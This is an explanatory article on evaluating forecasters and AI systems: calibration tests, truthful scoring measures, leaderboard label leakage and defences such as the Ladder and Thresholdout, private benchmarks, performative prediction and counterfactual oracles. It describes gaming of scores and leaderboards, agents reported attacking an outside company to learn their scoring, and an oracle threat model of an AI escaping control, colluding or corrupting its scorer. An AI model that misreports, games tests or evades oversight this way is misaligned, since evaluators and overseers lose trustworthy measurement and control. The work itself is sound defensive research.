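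### When a test can resist

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test and tries to pass it, so a calibration check is still informative about a forecaster that isn't trying to game it. If the forecaster is trying to game the check, the organiser has to change some other part of the set-up.

The organiser can require a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every round after every possible history. The theory would include statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain the day after is 80%", which the organiser could use even if tomorrow turned out dry. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of complete theories can accept the truth and resist manipulation. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski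 and Sandroni constructed a test with both properties without that assumption.

An AI model with fixed weights comes closer to a complete theory than a human expert does, because an organiser can run it on invented histories. But the number of possible histories doubles with every yes/no question, and the theorem does not specify how many rounds an organiser would need to expose a false theory.

Limits on computation can also help the organiser. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a single forecasting scheme can pass every calibration test that a computer could carry out, but no computer could carry out the scheme itself, so an AI forecaster can't use it. Even where a computable strategy exists, the general proofs do not guarantee that a forecaster can find it in a reasonable time. These limits do not protect ECE, because Foster and Vohra supplied an algorithm for faking a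 good score on it.

An organiser that knows something about the process can use a stricter test, because it can reject theories it knows are false. If it knew that all the events were independent and had the same probability, it could reject any forecaster whose reports kept changing. But Olszewski and Sandroni point out that such an organiser could estimate that probability from the data and would not need the forecaster.

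Finally, the organiser can bring in a second forecaster and group the rounds by both reports. Suppose A reports 70% and B reports 30% on the same 1,000 events. The share of those events that happen cannot match both reports. If A knows the true probabilities, the share will be close to 70%, and B will fail unless it rarely disagrees with A.

### Measures that reward honest reports

Other research assumes the forecaster knows the true probabilities and looks for calibration measures that give it no reason to misreport them. Haghtalab and colleagues set three requirements. A measure is complete if an honest forecaster's average error tends to zero, sound if the error of a systematically wrong forecaster does not, and truthful if honest reports minimise the expected error.

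Proper scores are truthful but not complete, because even correct probabilities can leave an average error that never approaches zero. For example, a forecaster that honestly reports 50% on fair coin tosses has an average squared error of 0.25, however many tosses there are. Expected calibration error (ECE) and smooth calibration error are complete and sound but not truthful.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose the subsampled smooth calibration error, or SSCE. The organiser draws a random subset of the rounds, including each round with probability 1/2, and calculates the smooth calibration error on that subset. The SSCE is the average of this error over all possible draws.

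This makes it harder to cancel earlier bad luck, because the forecaster cannot know which rounds will count together. In the coin example, the ten false reports reduce the total smooth calibration error from 5 to 0, but they reduce the SSCE only from about 2.9 to 2.1. Some incentive to misreport remains, but an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

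A low SSCE still does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a strategy with no such knowledge can keep its total SSCE over T rounds to the order of √T against any adversary. They wanted this property because it gives forecasters a target they can always reach.

Qiao and Zhao also require the error to limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Their step calibration error sums the gaps between outcome and report over all rounds with reports at or below some cutoff, using the cutoff that gives the largest total. A low error guarantees that people who take the forecasts at face value do almost as well as if they had known the base rate.

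Averaging this error over random subsets, as SSCE does, makes it truthful up to a constant factor when the events are independent. For dependent events, Qiao and Zhao prove that no complete measure can both protect users in this way and be approximately truthful. They recover a weaker guarantee by assuming that random noise slightly shifts each true probability, but this guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks.

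### Exact honesty, if all reports come first

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful when the forecaster submits all its reports before seeing any outcomes. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, works as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up the reports, subtract the number of events that happened and square the result.
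3. Add the two squares, divide by T² and average over all possible cutoffs.

The difference in a bin has two parts, the forecaster's total misreport and the luck of the outcomes. If the reports are fixed in advance and the events are independent, the two parts are unrelated, so the expected square is

(total misreport in the bin)² + the sum of p(1 − p) over the bin.

Each event adds p(1 − p) once, whichever bin it falls into, so the forecaster cannot reduce that part by moving reports between bins. An honest forecaster reduces the other part to zero. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's square by the number of events in it. Luck then counts for more in small bins, which gives the forecaster a reason to pool its reports.

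Suppose the forecaster in the coin example must submit all 110 reports before the first toss. Its expected ATB is 0.0021 if it is honest and 0.0041 if it reports 50% on the ten certain tails. If it can wait until it has seen 55 heads, the same false reports reduce its ATB from 0.0021 to 0. Its later misreports now depend on the earlier tosses, so the two parts are no longer unrelated.

ATB may also give a skilled forecaster and an unskilled one the same score. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 250 have a true probability of 90% and 750 have one of 10%. The informed system and the system that always reports 30% both have an expected ATB of 0.00009. If the organiser draws each question at random from a large pool with the same mix, the expected ATB of the system that always reports 30% rises to 0.00021, while the informed system's stays the same. Hartline and colleagues prove that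 honesty is strictly best in this second case, where expected ATB is calculated before anyone knows which questions will be drawn.

Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with more than two answers. They also correct a common measure that checks only the probability of the answer a model ranks first. Suppose the true probabilities of three answers are 50%, 40% and 10%, but a model reports 30%, 40% and 30%. It ranks the second answer highest, and its 40% confidence in that answer is accurate. Chance adds p(1 − p) to the error, where p is the true probability of the top-ranked answer. This comes to 0.24 for the false report and 0.25 for an honest one, so the false report scores better. The correction adds the probability that the top-ranked answer is wrong, which raises the error to 0.84 for the false report and 0.75 for the honest one, so the honest report scores better.

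One experiment used versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. With the standard measure, the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000. The truthful measures showed the same trend with both bin counts. This consistency is a practical reason to use them even if nobody is trying to cheat.

### Nearly exact honesty in sequence

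When outcomes arrive between reports, no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for independent events. In its simplest example, ten fair coin tosses come before ten certain heads. The chance that all ten tosses land tails is 1 in 1,024. If they do, an honest forecaster will have reported 50% ten times and seen no heads. By dishonestly reporting 50% for the ten certain heads as well, the forecaster would end with ten heads in 20 reports of 50%, which is perfect calibration.

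With enough rounds, any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the rounds must assign a lower error to the second record than to the first. The forecaster can therefore lower its expected error by reporting honestly except in that rare case. The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order.

The unavoidable gain from misreporting can be tiny because the opportunity is rare. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that comes very close to exact truthfulness in long sequences. It subtracts an allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error, counts any negative result as zero and adds a small multiple of the average squared error. One version they permit sets both the allowance and the multiplier to T^(−1/4), which is 0.31 in the coin example. The honest forecaster's calibration error of 0.045 then counts as zero, so the ten false reports can only increase the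 squared error, raising the forecaster's total from 0.070 to 0.077.

The measure also misses real miscalibration below the allowance. With 10,000 rounds, this version would miss a calibration error of up to 0.1. Shrinking the allowance faster makes the measure more sensitive but weakens the guarantee of honesty.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

A pass mark based on a proper score would not show whether a forecaster judged on its own knows anything. An expert that honestly forecasts fair coin tosses averages a log score of −0.693, so a test that accepts every honest expert cannot set its pass mark much higher. But a forecaster that reports 50% on everything also scores −0.693 on every question, whatever the outcome.

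If two forecasters answer the same questions, the organiser no longer needs to know how predictable the events were. Suppose the true probability is p, A reports a and B reports b. A's expected lead in quadratic score is

(p − b)² − (p − a)².

The term p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is, appears in both scores and cancels. If B reports the true probability, A cannot expect to outscore B, even by randomising. The comparison shows which forecaster was closer to the truth on average, but not whether either was close. A calibration test checks one forecaster's record for a mismatch between reports and outcomes, which the forecaster can remove without getting closer to the truth on individual questions.

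Foster and Hart argue that organisers should not use calibration scores to identify expertise. They also show how one forecaster can outscore another by correcting its miscalibration, which they call "calibeating". The overconfident system in the earlier example reported 99% and 1% when the true probabilities were 90% and 10%. A rival with access to these reports can replace each 99% with the share of earlier 99% questions that resolved yes, and do the same for each 1%. The rival needs no knowledge of the subject, and its average quadratic score would approach 0.910, compared with 0.902 for the original system.

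## How do repeated rounds give away the hidden test data?

Publishing scores reveals information about the hidden labels, because every score depends on them. If players are allowed to submit again after seeing a score, they can use that information to choose their next submission.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no labels and a player submits random guesses. A typical submission gets 50% right, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 such submissions gets about 54% right by luck, but it would get only about 50% right on new questions.

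Developers who try many prompts on the same benchmark and report the winner's score can overstate performance without meaning to cheat. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, and found that such scores can be too optimistic and can change the conclusion about which system to deploy. They propose that the developer finish the search and fix a shortlist before measuring anything, then split the questions repeatedly, each time choosing a winner on one part and scoring it on the other.

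### Reading labels from scores

A player learns more by combining scores than by picking the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the player submits random guesses, keeps those that got at least half the labels right, and takes a majority vote on each question. The kept submissions agree with the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table shows the expected results with 1,000 labels.

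| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

With k submissions and n labels, the gap between the published score and the true score grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n) until the published score nears 100%.

Tests that ask for probabilities can leak their labels even faster. Under the quadratic score, a report of q earns 2q − 1 more if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose a player reports 100%, 75% and 62.5% on three questions and 50% on all the others. The questions at 50% earn 0.75 each whatever the answer, while a yes rather than a no on the other three adds 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers gives a different total, so the player can work out all three labels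 from one score. If the organiser publishes the average over 1,000 questions to five decimal places, which was Kaggle's usual precision in 2015, the player can work out seven labels per submission and needs 143 submissions for the whole test.

The quadratic score is strictly proper, so these reports have a lower expected score than honest ones. The player accepts the loss because only its final submission needs to score well. A proper rule rewards honesty on each submission taken alone, but it doesn't stop a player from using some submissions to gather information for other submissions.

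### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle's main defence is to split the hidden labels into two parts. One part determines the public leaderboard, which players see during the contest. The other determines the private leaderboard, which ranks the submissions after the contest ends. Kaggle also limits how often players may submit.

Blum and Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack on a test with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Its final submission scored far above chance on the public leaderboard but close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

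The private labels are safe only while nobody sees scores based on them. If the organiser ranks each team by its best private score, a team with 100 submissions gains the same four points by luck as before. Asking each team to choose one submission before the private scores appear removes this advantage. The labels also start to leak if the organiser reuses them in its next contest.

Real contests do not always show much overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The top 50 submissions generally scored slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones, probably because the public part happened to have harder cases. A determined player could use the attack, but there is no sign that the leading teams in this contest did.

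### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, protects the public leaderboard by publishing a new score only when a player has clearly improved. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as one percentage point, and then follows these steps:

1. It calculates the new submission's score on the hidden labels but does not publish it yet.
2. If the score beats the player's published best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
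3. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again.

Suppose the published best is 70% and a submission must beat it by more than one percentage point to change the leaderboard. A submission that gets 70.4% right leaves the leaderboard at 70%, and the player learns only that the submission did not beat the published best by more than a point. A submission that gets 71.6% right moves the leaderboard to 72%.

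The majority-vote attack needs many slightly different scores, and the Ladder publishes very few. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement is about η or more, so the published best can change only about 1/η times. Everything a player learns from the leaderboard therefore fits in a short list of the rounds when the best score changed and its new values. The number of possible lists limits how many different submissions the player could make, and Blum and Hardt add up the chances that each of these submissions has a misleading score.

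They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, in any round, between the published best score and the true score of the best submission so far. After k submissions on n labels, the probability that this error exceeds ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1).

For 1,000 submissions and a margin of five points, about 50,500 labels are enough to keep the error within ten points with 95% probability. With 1,000 labels, even the best margin only guarantees an error within about 36 points. These are worst-case figures. For k submissions and n labels, a suitable margin keeps the error at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so extra submissions add very little to it, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k.

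No leaderboard can bring the error below the order of √(log k / n), even if players fix all their submissions in advance. Luck raises the best score among k random submissions by an amount of the same order, so the Ladder cannot remove the four points in the opening example. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap to this limit with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as many labels instead of eight times as many.

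For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that calculates the margin automatically, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They attacked this version with a vote among the submissions that had raised the published score, and the error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest random submission. Because each new record makes the next one harder to set, 1,000 random submissions would set only about seven records even with no margin.

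Applying the Ladder to the Photo Quality submissions barely changed the ranking, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. This suggests that the protection reduces accuracy only slightly, though the teams had made their submissions under Kaggle's rules. A live contest could turn out differently, because players would get no feedback on real improvements smaller than the margin.

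A player can weaken the guarantee by opening several accounts, each with its own published best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which works even if some players have several accounts.

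### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only a player's best score. Researchers often want to check every idea they try, including those that fail. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a method for this called Thresholdout. It uses a training set, which the researcher can see, and a holdout set, which only the organiser can see. For each model the researcher submits, the organiser takes these steps:

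1. It calculates the model's score on both sets.
2. If the gap between the two scores is below a threshold, such as 0.04, the organiser returns the training score. It adds random noise to the threshold so that the researcher cannot locate the exact cutoff.
3. If the gap is larger, the organiser returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

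In the second step, the researcher gets back a number they already had and learns only that the two scores are close. The organiser reveals more about the holdout set only when the researcher's model has overfitted the training set, and the budget limits how often that can happen.

The proof relies on differential privacy, a standard under which changing one data point barely changes the probability of any answer. If no single label has much effect on the answers, the researcher cannot build a model that fits the quirks of those labels. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models the organiser can check accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided B grows more slowly than the square of that size.

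They demonstrated the problem on simulated data with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. A simulated researcher kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. It then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting model appeared to get over 63% right on both sets, although no model could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the researcher no longer overfitted the holdout set. In a second simulation, where 20 variables carried information, the researcher still found a good model using Thresholdout.

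Dwork and colleagues used less noise in these simulations than their proof requires. To check 1,000 models to within ten percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the proof's formula requires about 17 million holdout cases, far more than most organisers have. The evidence that the method helps with holdout sets of ordinary size therefore comes more from the simulations than from the theorem, and the simulations cover only one kind of overfitting.

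### Why a random private benchmark rewards broad ability

A developer that knows what kinds of task a benchmark contains can gain an advantage without any labels, by training its model for those tasks and neglecting everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies how an organiser can prevent this when it has tests for only some of the abilities that matter. The paper has a footer from NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, but its acceptance there is unconfirmed.

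Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the organiser can test three of them. The developer divides its training effort among the tasks, and the model's score on each task is the square root of that task's share of the effort. If the organiser publishes its three tasks, the developer gives each a third of its effort. The model then scores 0.58 on those three and zero on the rest, an average of 0.17 over all ten.

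Suppose the organiser keeps its three tasks secret and scores the model on one of them, drawn at random. A developer that thinks any of the ten tasks could be drawn does best by spreading its effort evenly across them. The model then scores 0.32 on every task, so it also averages 0.32 over all ten.

The developer maximises its expected score, weighting each task by the probability it assigns to that task being tested. Drawing a task at random leaves this expected score unchanged, just as scoring a random sample of predictions does. Secrecy therefore encourages broad training only if the developer believes the test could be broad. If it correctly guessed the organiser's only three tasks, it would train for those three.

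Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B times the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the tasks' importance and their real importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same group of tasks. If the beliefs match the real importance, the loss is zero.

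### How repeated draws reveal the benchmark

One task gives a very noisy score, so an organiser would normally average several. If it draws k tasks from a private pool of N without repeats, the variance of the average is

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the pool. When k is much smaller than N, this is about σ²/k, so four tasks halve the typical error of a single one.

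Drawing more tasks also teaches the developer more about the pool. In the repeated version of the model, the developer sees which tasks the organiser drew after each round and updates its beliefs. Let m be the number of draws it has seen and F the number of tasks that matter. Truong and colleagues bound the misalignment, meaning the loss from training for the test instead of for what matters, by

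4Bm/(m + F).

A developer can never make society lose more than B, so the bound is uninformative once m exceeds F/3. The table uses 400 tasks that matter, a private pool of 90 and a σ of 0.2.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error of the score | Bound after 10 rounds | Rounds before the bound says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 × B | 133 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.36 × B | 33 |
| 16 | 0.05 | None | 8 |
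| 64 | 0.01 | None | 2 |

A slightly more careful version of the same argument tightens the bound by replacing 4B with 2B, which keeps the bound informative until m reaches F.

A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes a developer who is slow to change their beliefs. It treats the developer's initial beliefs as if they rested on F earlier observations, although the theorem as stated gives them a total weight of only one. With that weight, the F in the denominator becomes 1, and the bound is uninformative after a single draw. How long a private benchmark keeps its value therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers change their beliefs, which cannot be derived from the theory.

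The organiser can respond by changing what it tests. In the extended model, it finds tasks that its benchmark neglects, for instance through user complaints, and shifts a fraction of the test's weight towards them each round, so what the developer learned from old draws goes out of date. Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. This number rises when the organiser corrects its benchmark faster. The formula adds the variance of the score to the misalignment, so the best number also depends on how heavily an organiser weighs a noisy leaderboard against narrow training.

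### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of 48 AI systems on 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. In the model, each question is a mixture of eight skills. They then simulated a developer with a limited training budget and an organiser whose 90 tasks, out of 400, covered only four of the skills.

In the one-round version, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks built a model close to the best possible one for society when the organiser drew its task at random. When the organiser published a fixed set of tasks instead, the model fell well short of that, however many tasks the set contained.

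Over 200 rounds without correction, misalignment kept growing, and it grew faster when the organiser drew more tasks per round. When the organiser shifted 10% or 20% of the test's weight each round, misalignment rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the organiser drew many tasks and corrected slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.

The experiment uses real answers from AI systems but simulates the developer, who responds to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. It shows that the trade-off appears in tasks with a realistic structure, but provides no evidence about how actual developers react to a private benchmark. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check an organiser's work.

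### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) address benchmark-specific training without relying on secrecy. In their model, each developer has a system with some underlying quality, can pay for benchmark-specific training to raise the system's score, and earns a reward based on its rank. They prove that current benchmarks generally lead to contests with no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of this training.

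For example, two developers, A and B, might compete for a first place worth $10 million. Without special training, A's system would score 60 and B's would score 58, and each extra point costs $1 million. If A spends nothing, B can overtake it for a little over $2 million, and A can then retake the lead for slightly more than nothing. They keep outbidding each other until B would have to spend more than first place is worth. B then stops spending, so A no longer needs to spend either, and the cycle starts again. The leaderboard scores therefore depend on the stage of the cycle as well as on quality.

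Chen and colleagues' remedy, tune-before-test, is for the organiser to train every system on the same small amount of benchmark-specific data before testing it. Further training of the same kind then brings much smaller gains. If each extra point now cost $6 million, B would have to spend more than $12 million to win a prize of $10 million, so neither developer would spend anything and A would rank first. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only equilibrium is for no developer to spend anything, and that this ranks the systems by quality.

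They also checked on one benchmark whether returns diminish quickly enough. After 3,000 steps of common training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking, about 128 times as many. The method requires developers to let the organiser train their systems, which a company with a proprietary model may refuse to do. The theory also assumes that developers know how good one another's systems are.

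### Alarms and sealed tests

An organiser can also design a benchmark so that leaked answers are easier to detect. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) uses questions with several correct answers and puts only one, chosen at random, in the answer key. For example, a question might ask for 7 × 8 and tell the model to add 1 if a coin lands heads. Both 56 and 57 are correct, but the key contains only one. A model that can solve every such question scores about 50% on average, so a score well above 50% is a strong sign that the model has seen the key or that its developer has overfitted to it.

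On 1,000 questions of this kind, an honest model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 55% or more. The organiser must allow for repeated attempts, because the best of 100 honest submissions will reach about 54%. The alarm can also miss cheating by weaker models. A model that can solve 60% of the questions scores about 30% without cheating. If it has also memorised a fifth of the key, it scores about 44%, still below the cap. The alarm also makes the scores somewhat less precise, because halving every score halves the differences between models.

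Another weakness of private benchmarks is that somebody has to run the model on the questions, so the organiser must either send its questions to the developer or obtain a copy of the model. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the model runs on the questions inside a secure computing environment on Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks confirm that Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. The pilot tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, and its partners included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons.

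A sealed environment stops the questions from leaking while the model answers them, but it does not limit what a developer can learn from the scores afterwards. A developer that submitted 100 versions of its model and saw every score could still choose the version that scored highest by luck. To also protect the labels, an organiser could combine the sealed environment with the Ladder or a strict limit on submissions.

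These safeguards depend on the player learning about the test only through the questions and scores it receives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents being tested had attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

### What future events solve

FutureEval and ForecastBench use events that have not happened yet because these have no labels to leak. A player cannot work out next month's outcomes from last month's scores, even if the organiser publishes those scores to many decimal places. The player can still learn from past outcomes, but these are public, and using them is part of forecasting.

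Luck still affects scores when bots predict future events. If 100 bots guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no events, the best will get about 54% right. But each new round brings new outcomes, and on those the winner would probably fall back to about 50%. An organiser who reuses the same hidden labels can't correct for luck this way.

Backtests lack this protection because their outcomes already exist. If a developer repeatedly adjusts its system and reruns the same backtest, its scores will gradually become too high, as they would for a player on a public leaderboard. Even a single run can have the leaks that Paleka and colleagues found in search results and in the questions themselves. The Ladder and limits on submissions don't prevent these leaks, because they reveal the answer before the system receives any score.

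If the questions ask about events a year ahead, developers may already have replaced the model by the time they see its first scores. Organisers can ask about the next few weeks instead, but the scores then measure only short-term forecasting.

Future events can also be closely related. If the scores on N questions have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

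N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent scores. With 500 questions and a correlation of 5%, that is about 19. New rounds help less than their number suggests if one event affects several of them. A recession, for example, could decide questions about employment, share prices and interest rates for many months, and a system that had bet heavily on it could lead for several rounds because of a single lucky guess.

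## What if a prediction changes what happens?

The proofs so far assume that a report doesn't affect the outcome, but a published forecast can. If a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

Suppose that after a system reports q, an event happens with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. A report is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. The only self-consistent report here is 50%, the solution to q = 0.1 + 0.8q. Although the log score is strictly proper, the system can get a higher expected score by reporting something else.

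| Report | Probability of the event after the report | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13.2% | −0.460 |
| 50% (self-consistent) | 50% | −0.693 |
| 70% | 66% | −0.645 |
| 96% | 86.8% | −0.460 |
| 99% | 89.2% | −0.506 |

A report of 96% is wrong by about nine percentage points, which lowers the system's expected score by 0.07. But it also makes the event much easier to predict, which raises the score by 0.30. A report of 4% gets the same score by making the event less likely. Under the quadratic score, the self-consistent report has the lowest expected score of any report, 0.75, compared with 0.90 for a report of 0% or 100%.

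Sometimes no prediction is self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction above 70% is therefore too high, and any prediction of 70% or less is too low. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which denies the patient the extra care.

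### How far the best report strays

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how large these errors can be. Write f(q) for the event's probability after report q, and G for the convex curve behind the scoring rule. The expected score is the height at f(q) of the tangent drawn at q, or G(q) + G′(q) · (f(q) − q). Setting its slope to zero gives

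q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q) / G″(q).

The left side is the error in the best report. The slope f′(q) measures how strongly the report influences the event. The error is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or if G is flat there. For the log and quadratic scores, G is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the only self-consistent report is not the best one. For a randomly drawn smooth f, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the range.

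For the quadratic score, the error is at most half the slope. If raising the report by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by two, the slope is 0.2 and the error is at most ten points. With that slope, if a report of 70% would make the event's probability exactly 70%, the forecaster still maximizes the expected score by reporting 76.7%, which makes the probability 71.3%. With a slope of 0.01, the error is at most half a point. The problem is therefore negligible for most competition questions but serious for forecasts that many people act on.

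On yes/no questions, an organiser who knows the largest possible slope can make the error as small as they like. According to the formula, they need a curve for which G′/G″ is small everywhere, such as G(q) = e^(Kq)/K, where the ratio is 1/K. With K = 80, the best report in the opening example is 55% and the event's probability is 54%, so the report is accurate to within one point, but it is still five points from the self-consistent report.

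The stakes under this rule are extremely uneven. A small misreport near 67% is penalized about 600,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%, so a model trained with the rule might learn very little about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a mathematical model of yes/no questions that includes audits.

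The choice of scoring rule can also affect which outcome the AI's prediction makes more likely. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent reports are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, but the best report is about 97%, which raises the probability of a run to about 94%. The exponential rule would make the AI more accurate but would still favour the highest self-consistent report. An organiser who knew in advance that a low probability was the better result could use the mirror image of the rule to favour the lowest one.

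Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the quadratic score. The straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities, each a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. These cases were random linear functions, so they show that large errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

A training process may avoid the problem if it treats past outcomes as fixed. Suppose a developer repeatedly publishes a model's forecast, observes how often the event happens and retrains the model to report that frequency. In the opening example, a first report of 96% is followed by reports of 86.8% and 79.4%, and after ten rounds the report is about 55%. The reports approach 50% because each round fits the model to the last round's outcomes and doesn't reward it for influencing them. In the hospital example, the same procedure would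 never settle, because the prediction would keep crossing the 70% threshold.

Hudson lists several ways a model could still learn to influence outcomes. It might search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models scored best after deployment. A model trained only on historical data might still aim to score well when used in a setting where its reports affect outcomes.

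### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about such a system: it is extremely intelligent, it wants to escape its operators' control, and at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it. Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for writing that answer. It works as follows:

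1. The operators ask about something that an automatic system can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. The probability of hiding it is small.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

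The oracle can earn points only if nobody reads its report, and an unread report cannot affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability of the event given that its report stays hidden. Withholding points at random, as the draw does, doesn't reward false reports.

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If the event in the opening example has a 30% chance when the forecast stays hidden, the oracle reports 30%. Once people read that, the probability becomes 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

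This gap is useful for some purposes. An operator deciding whether to prevent a bank run needs the probability of a run if no warning is given. But the operator must be willing not to intervene when the draw hides the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast.

The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second answer. This rule may be hard to follow when the question is urgent.

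The design assumes that the oracle aims only to maximize its reward in the current episode, meaning one question and its scoring. An oracle that also aimed for later versions of itself to score well could write a persuasive answer in case people read it. Shutting the oracle down prevents it from collecting a later reward but doesn't determine its goals. Training a system on one episode at a time doesn't prove that it has learned to ignore later episodes.

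Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the same requirement for another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list of safe ones. An oracle whose goal covered several questions could give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two such oracles could also split a dangerous message between them if the operators cannot check the first oracle's answer before asking the second.

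A sceptic could object that an oracle might find an answer that corrupts the automatic scorer or alters the data the scorer reads, with nobody watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the scorer cannot be manipulated. This assumption is more plausible when the scorer only compares two numbers than when it has to interpret text, so the design suits forecasts better than open-ended advice.

Another objection is that the oracle learns slowly. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the oracle gets useful feedback on only one question in 100. The developer can train it on historical data first, then use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. The developer should also leave the published answers out of training, because a learning algorithm could treat their zero rewards as information about the answers' quality.

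Finally, the oracle could still produce a harmful answer by accident. The design removes the incentive to look for one, but it doesn't include a check on the answers the operators read.

### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast often affects an event only because somebody reads it and chooses an action based on it. In that case, the organiser can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, for example one forecast of the number of infections with social distancing and another without it.

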